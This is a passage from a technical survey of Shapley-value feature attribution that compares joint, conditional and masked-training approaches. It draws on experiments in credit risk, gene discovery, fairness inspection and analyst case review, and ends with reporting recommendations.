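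They address this by including masked texts in training. For each text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

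Training with masks also changed how explanations scored. One test keeps only the most important tokens and measures how much confidence the model loses. On SNLI, a random search found tokens that raised the ordinary model's confidence 1.5 points above its level for the full text. For the model trained with masks, keeping the best tokens from such a search still lowered confidence by 15 points. Confidence is evidently easier to push to an extreme on unfamiliar inputs.

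Masked training also changed the comparison between methods. With the ordinary model, the loss in the same test was 44 points for tokens chosen by integrated gradients and 20 for those chosen by LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs. With masked training, the losses were 33 and 27. Much of the apparent gap between the two methods therefore depended on how the model handled strange texts.

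A network trained in this way learns to predict the label from the visible tokens alone. Its output for a masked text therefore approximates the conditional average without a language model to fill the gaps, much as Frye and colleagues' surrogate does for tabular data. It also has the same drawback, which is that other tokens can make up for the missing one.

*The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* shows how masked training changes a linear regression model. Replacing random values with the feature's mean during training has the same effect as penalising features whose contributions cancel each other. When two features are nearly identical, the penalty favours equal contributions. For the temperature sensors, this removes the arbitrary choice between $6x_1 - 5x_2$ and $x_1$. If training replaces half of all values, each sensor gets a weight of 2/3. The weights add up to more than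 1 to compensate for missing readings, so the model overshoots by a third when both readings are present. Hase and colleagues limit this kind of error by also training on every complete text.

Masked training is therefore an option for developers who can still choose how to train their model. It cannot explain a network already in use, because retraining may change which features the network relies on.

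## Experiments on which choice serves which purpose

A few studies compare the fillings by how well they serve an external goal, such as lowering an applicant's predicted risk or finding the genes behind a drug response. The results depend on the goal, and sometimes the test's design largely determines which method does best.

### Lowering an applicant's predicted risk

In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with joint sampling and once with conditional sampling. They then reset up to ten features to their means in that order and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each step. (The log odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and logistic regression is linear on this scale.)

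Resetting features in the order given by joint sampling lowered the predicted risk far more. The reduction varied widely between applicants because those already close to the average or with a low risk could gain little.

The direction of this result follows from the algebra. For a linear model, joint sampling attributes $b_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$ to feature $i$, which is how much the output falls when someone resets that feature to its mean. Ranking features by this number therefore gives the best possible order, so conditional sampling could at best have matched it. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and an applicant has the standardised values (1, 1.2). Conditional sampling attributes 0.46 to $x_1$ and 0.54 to $x_2$, so the applicant would start by resetting $x_2$, which has no effect on the output.

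The test changes one feature at a time and holds the others fixed, which is how joint sampling defines an effect. Real applicants can't always do that. Paying off a loan changes several entries on the form at once, and applicants can't change their age at will. Advising them on what to change therefore requires a causal model of the applicant, as causal Shapley values do. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that conditional sampling is a poor guide to which entries the bank's model responds to.

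### Finding causal genes

The second experiment in the same paper used gene expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus normally distributed noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. They ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values and, for each position in the ranking, counted how many of the 40 appeared at or above it.

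Both rankings beat a random order, and conditional sampling found more causal genes at each position in the ranking, probably because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. If it keeps the wrong one, joint sampling gives the causal gene an attribution of zero for every patient. With conditional sampling and a correlation of 0.9, the causal gene's attributions are typically about 70% as large as those of the gene that replaced it.

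However, a gene that is correlated with a causal one gains credit in the same way. Researchers can use the ranking to choose which genes to test in a laboratory, but it can't show which gene in a group of correlated genes is the cause.

Chen and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the attribution method. An Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which makes the model spread weight across correlated genes. They found more causal genes by joint sampling with an Elastic Net than with a Lasso, and they describe this combination as about as effective as conditional sampling with a Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the matrices for conditional sampling took six hours on a laptop.

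A researcher who can still choose the model may therefore not need conditional sampling. But the simulated response was a plain sum of genes, which suits linear regression. Chen and colleagues leave open whether either approach would work for scientific discovery with nonlinear models.

### Detecting unequal treatment

A model can treat two groups differently even when its outputs have the same distribution in both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so that the biases cancel in the predictions. To look for such cases, Mougan, Ferrara and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compute Shapley values for each person's prediction and train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict the person's group from those values.

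They measure the inspector's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the attributions contain no information about the group, the AUC is 0.5. The test doesn't require knowing the correct outcomes, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses it to monitor models after deployment.

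Mougan and colleagues compared joint and conditional sampling of the other features on four prediction tasks from US census data, with "White" and "Other" as the two groups. The AUC for predicting income was 0.736438 with joint sampling and 0.736439 with conditional sampling. The differences for employment, mobility and travel time were just as negligible.

This is weak evidence that the choice is unimportant, because both the model and the inspector were linear. Under the Gaussian formula, the two kinds of Shapley values for a linear model are linear functions of the inputs. As long as one set can be converted into the other, a linear inspector can extract the same information from both, even if the individual attributions are very different.

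The inspector's coefficients for the income task also agreed to about four decimal places, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. This agreement, which linearity does not guarantee, suggests that the two sets of attributions were almost identical. That would be surprising if features such as age, marital status and relationship were strongly correlated in these data.

The choice of distribution can matter when the model ignores a feature. Suppose an inspector is checking whether a lender's model treats two groups unequally. The model uses only income, which has the same distribution in both groups. It ignores account balances, which are correlated with income but are higher in one group. With joint sampling, the balance gets zero attribution and the inspector finds nothing. With conditional sampling, the balance gets an attribution proportional to its value, from which the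 inspector can partly infer the group. The inspector would then report unequal treatment, even though the model uses nothing on which the groups differ.

The inspector can also find proxies without conditional sampling. In the main income experiment, which used boosted trees, its coefficients indicated that education was a strong source of differences between racial groups and that weekly working hours were a weaker one.

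### Analysts reviewing risk cases

None of the experiments above had people read explanations, but one by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, two on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences generated from them, such as a note that the person's age was high. They judged each case as "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

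Participants saw attributions from one of eight value functions, chosen at random, or in some cases no explanation. The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, while those for confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation.

| Filling | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean filling | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
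| Joint sampling | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Independent sampling | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional sampling | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Participants rated independent sampling clearest. An odds ratio of 1.52 would raise a 50% share of explanations rated clear to about 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to understand. But joint sampling is at least as true to the model, and the two methods' attributions largely agreed. Given the standard errors of 0.19 and 0.14, the difference in clarity between the two methods could also be due to chance.

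Conditional sampling raised confidence the most, but no value function reliably improved accuracy. The error in the model's score affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. However, the standard errors imply a 95% interval for the accuracy odds ratio of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 for joint sampling and 0.8 to 1.7 for independent sampling, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is concerning, but it doesn't prove that people followed the model more often. A direct test would count how often they accepted the model's incorrect scores.

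The study also found that common numerical tests did not predict which explanations people find useful. For example, the method that concentrated its attributions on the fewest features was among those that participants found confusing. A good score on such a test is therefore not a reason to choose a filling when the explanations are for human readers.

### A causal argument against conditional sampling

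Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that joint sampling is always preferable when features are correlated. He considers the two orders in which two features can become known. If $x_1$ comes first, its conditional contribution includes everything it predicts about $x_2$, as if $x_1$ caused $x_2$. If $x_2$ comes first, the roles are reversed. The conditional Shapley value averages over the two orders, so Rozenfeld concludes that it averages over two contradictory causal graphs.

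For asymmetric Shapley values, the average over the two possible causal directions equals the conditional Shapley value. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 and the input (2, 1), $x_1$ gets 3.8 if it is the cause of $x_2$ and 1.1 if it is the effect. The average is 2.45, which is its conditional Shapley value. This equality doesn't hold for the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which give $x_1$ 2.9 and 1.55 in the same two cases, an average of about 2.2.

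Rozenfeld concludes that conditional sampling is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. This is a good argument against reading conditional attributions as effects. It is a weaker argument against using them to measure information, since learning one feature changes the best guess of another, regardless of which causes which.

He calls the extrapolation problem of joint sampling practical, because it comes from sparse data or from models that extrapolate poorly. That is fair if the goal is to describe the program, but for a claim about the world the problem can be one of principle, as it was for the two temperature sensors that always agreed.

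### Whether either choice measures importance

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) rejects both options as general measures of importance and calls the choice a catch-22. Joint sampling evaluates the model on impossible inputs. For example, if a dataset includes an engineered feature $x_3 = x_1x_2$, almost any value of $x_3$ borrowed from another row will contradict the known $x_1$ and $x_2$. The paper cites work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial rows used by KernelSHAP, so the explanations look fair.

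Conditional sampling avoids those rows but requires many conditional distributions, and its results depend on which features count as players. A duplicate can even change the attribution of a feature that it does not copy. For example, if $f = x_Ax_B$, the features are independent with mean zero, and the input is (1, 1), each feature gets 1/2. If the list also includes $x_C$, an exact copy of $x_B$, then $x_A$ gets 2/3 and the two copies get 1/6 each. The copies' total is 1/3 instead of the original 1/2, so summing attributions after the calculation does not always undo the effect of a duplicate. Treating the copies as a single player from the start restores the original attributions.

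Chen and colleagues reply that which variant of Shapley values to use depends on the purpose. For example, a bank's customer wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist wants to know about the disease. This seems right, and Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. But it doesn't answer all of Kumar and colleagues' objections, some of which apply even when the features are independent and the two variants give the same values.

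If $f = x_1x_2x_3$ and the features are independent with mean zero, each feature gets a third of the output, whatever its value. For the input (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Yet raising $x_1$ by one adds only 0.1 to the output, while raising $x_3$ by one adds 10. The equal split is a reasonable account of how the output came about, since resetting any one feature to its mean would make the output zero, but it does not show which change would have the largest effect.

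Attributions can also mislead people who want advice on raising their score, even when the model has only one feature. Let $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is standard normal. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets an attribution of 2. Their score is already at its maximum, and any change in $x$ would lower it, but they might read the positive attribution as a reason to increase $x$. To find out what a change would do, one has to run the model on the changed input.

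Two later papers make a related objection in logical terms. In both, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can credit irrelevant features and give relevant ones zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

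A feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even when it isn't needed to guarantee the prediction. Let the output be 1 unless $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, with both features independent and each equal to 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output, so $x_2$ isn't needed. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is −1/8, because $x_2 = 1$ makes an output of 1 less likely while $x_1$ is unknown. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* calls this attribution incorrect, which assumes that a feature is important only if it is needed to guarantee the prediction. If the goal is to find such a guarantee, it is better to search directly for the smallest sets of features whose values are sufficient for the prediction.

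### What to report about the filling

The filling can change an attribution's size, sign and rank, so readers need to know which one a study used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. Three items directly concern the filling: the baseline or reference distribution, the value function, and the known failure modes that apply to the data. Other items cover how the study groups features and how many samples it uses.

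The worked example is a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained by the joint-sampling version of TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows. The reported correlation between income and the ratio of debt to income is 0.71. The example includes the claim that there is no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact. That is true only for the chosen 1,000 rows, since another 1,000 would give slightly different attributions.

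For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using joint sampling by default and discussing conditional sampling when the correlation is structural, for instance when one column is a function of another. This is a reasonable default for explaining a model. For claims about the world, a report should also include how often the altered inputs leave the data manifold and whether the attributions persist after retraining, neither of which is explicitly on the checklist. With conditional sampling, readers also need to know how well the estimated distribution fits the data.

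Most of this fits in a few lines. A lender might write that it used joint sampling with 1,000 randomly chosen applicants as the background, that it treated the region columns as one feature, and that the attributions describe the model's response to its inputs and do not measure the effect of a change in income.

### Choices by purpose

The first of these recommendations rests on a proof, but the others rest mainly on one or two experiments, mostly with simple models.

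| Purpose | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a network | Joint sampling, with individual curves to reveal interactions | A feature that the network ignores gets exactly zero |
| Advising an applicant | Joint sampling to shortlist inputs, then a run of the model with the proposed change; a causal model if one change affects other features | The loan test by Chen and colleagues, which favours joint sampling by design; the one-feature example by Kumar and colleagues shows why the extra run is necessary |
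| Finding proxies | Conditional sampling to detect shared information, or joint sampling with an inspector to find which used features differ between groups | The census experiment by Frye and colleagues, in which sex kept its conditional importance after retraining; the income experiment by Mougan and colleagues |
| Learning about the world | Conditional sampling for a sparse model, or joint sampling for a model that spreads weight across correlated features; a causal model for claims about effects | The gene test by Chen and colleagues, with a simulated outcome and linear models |
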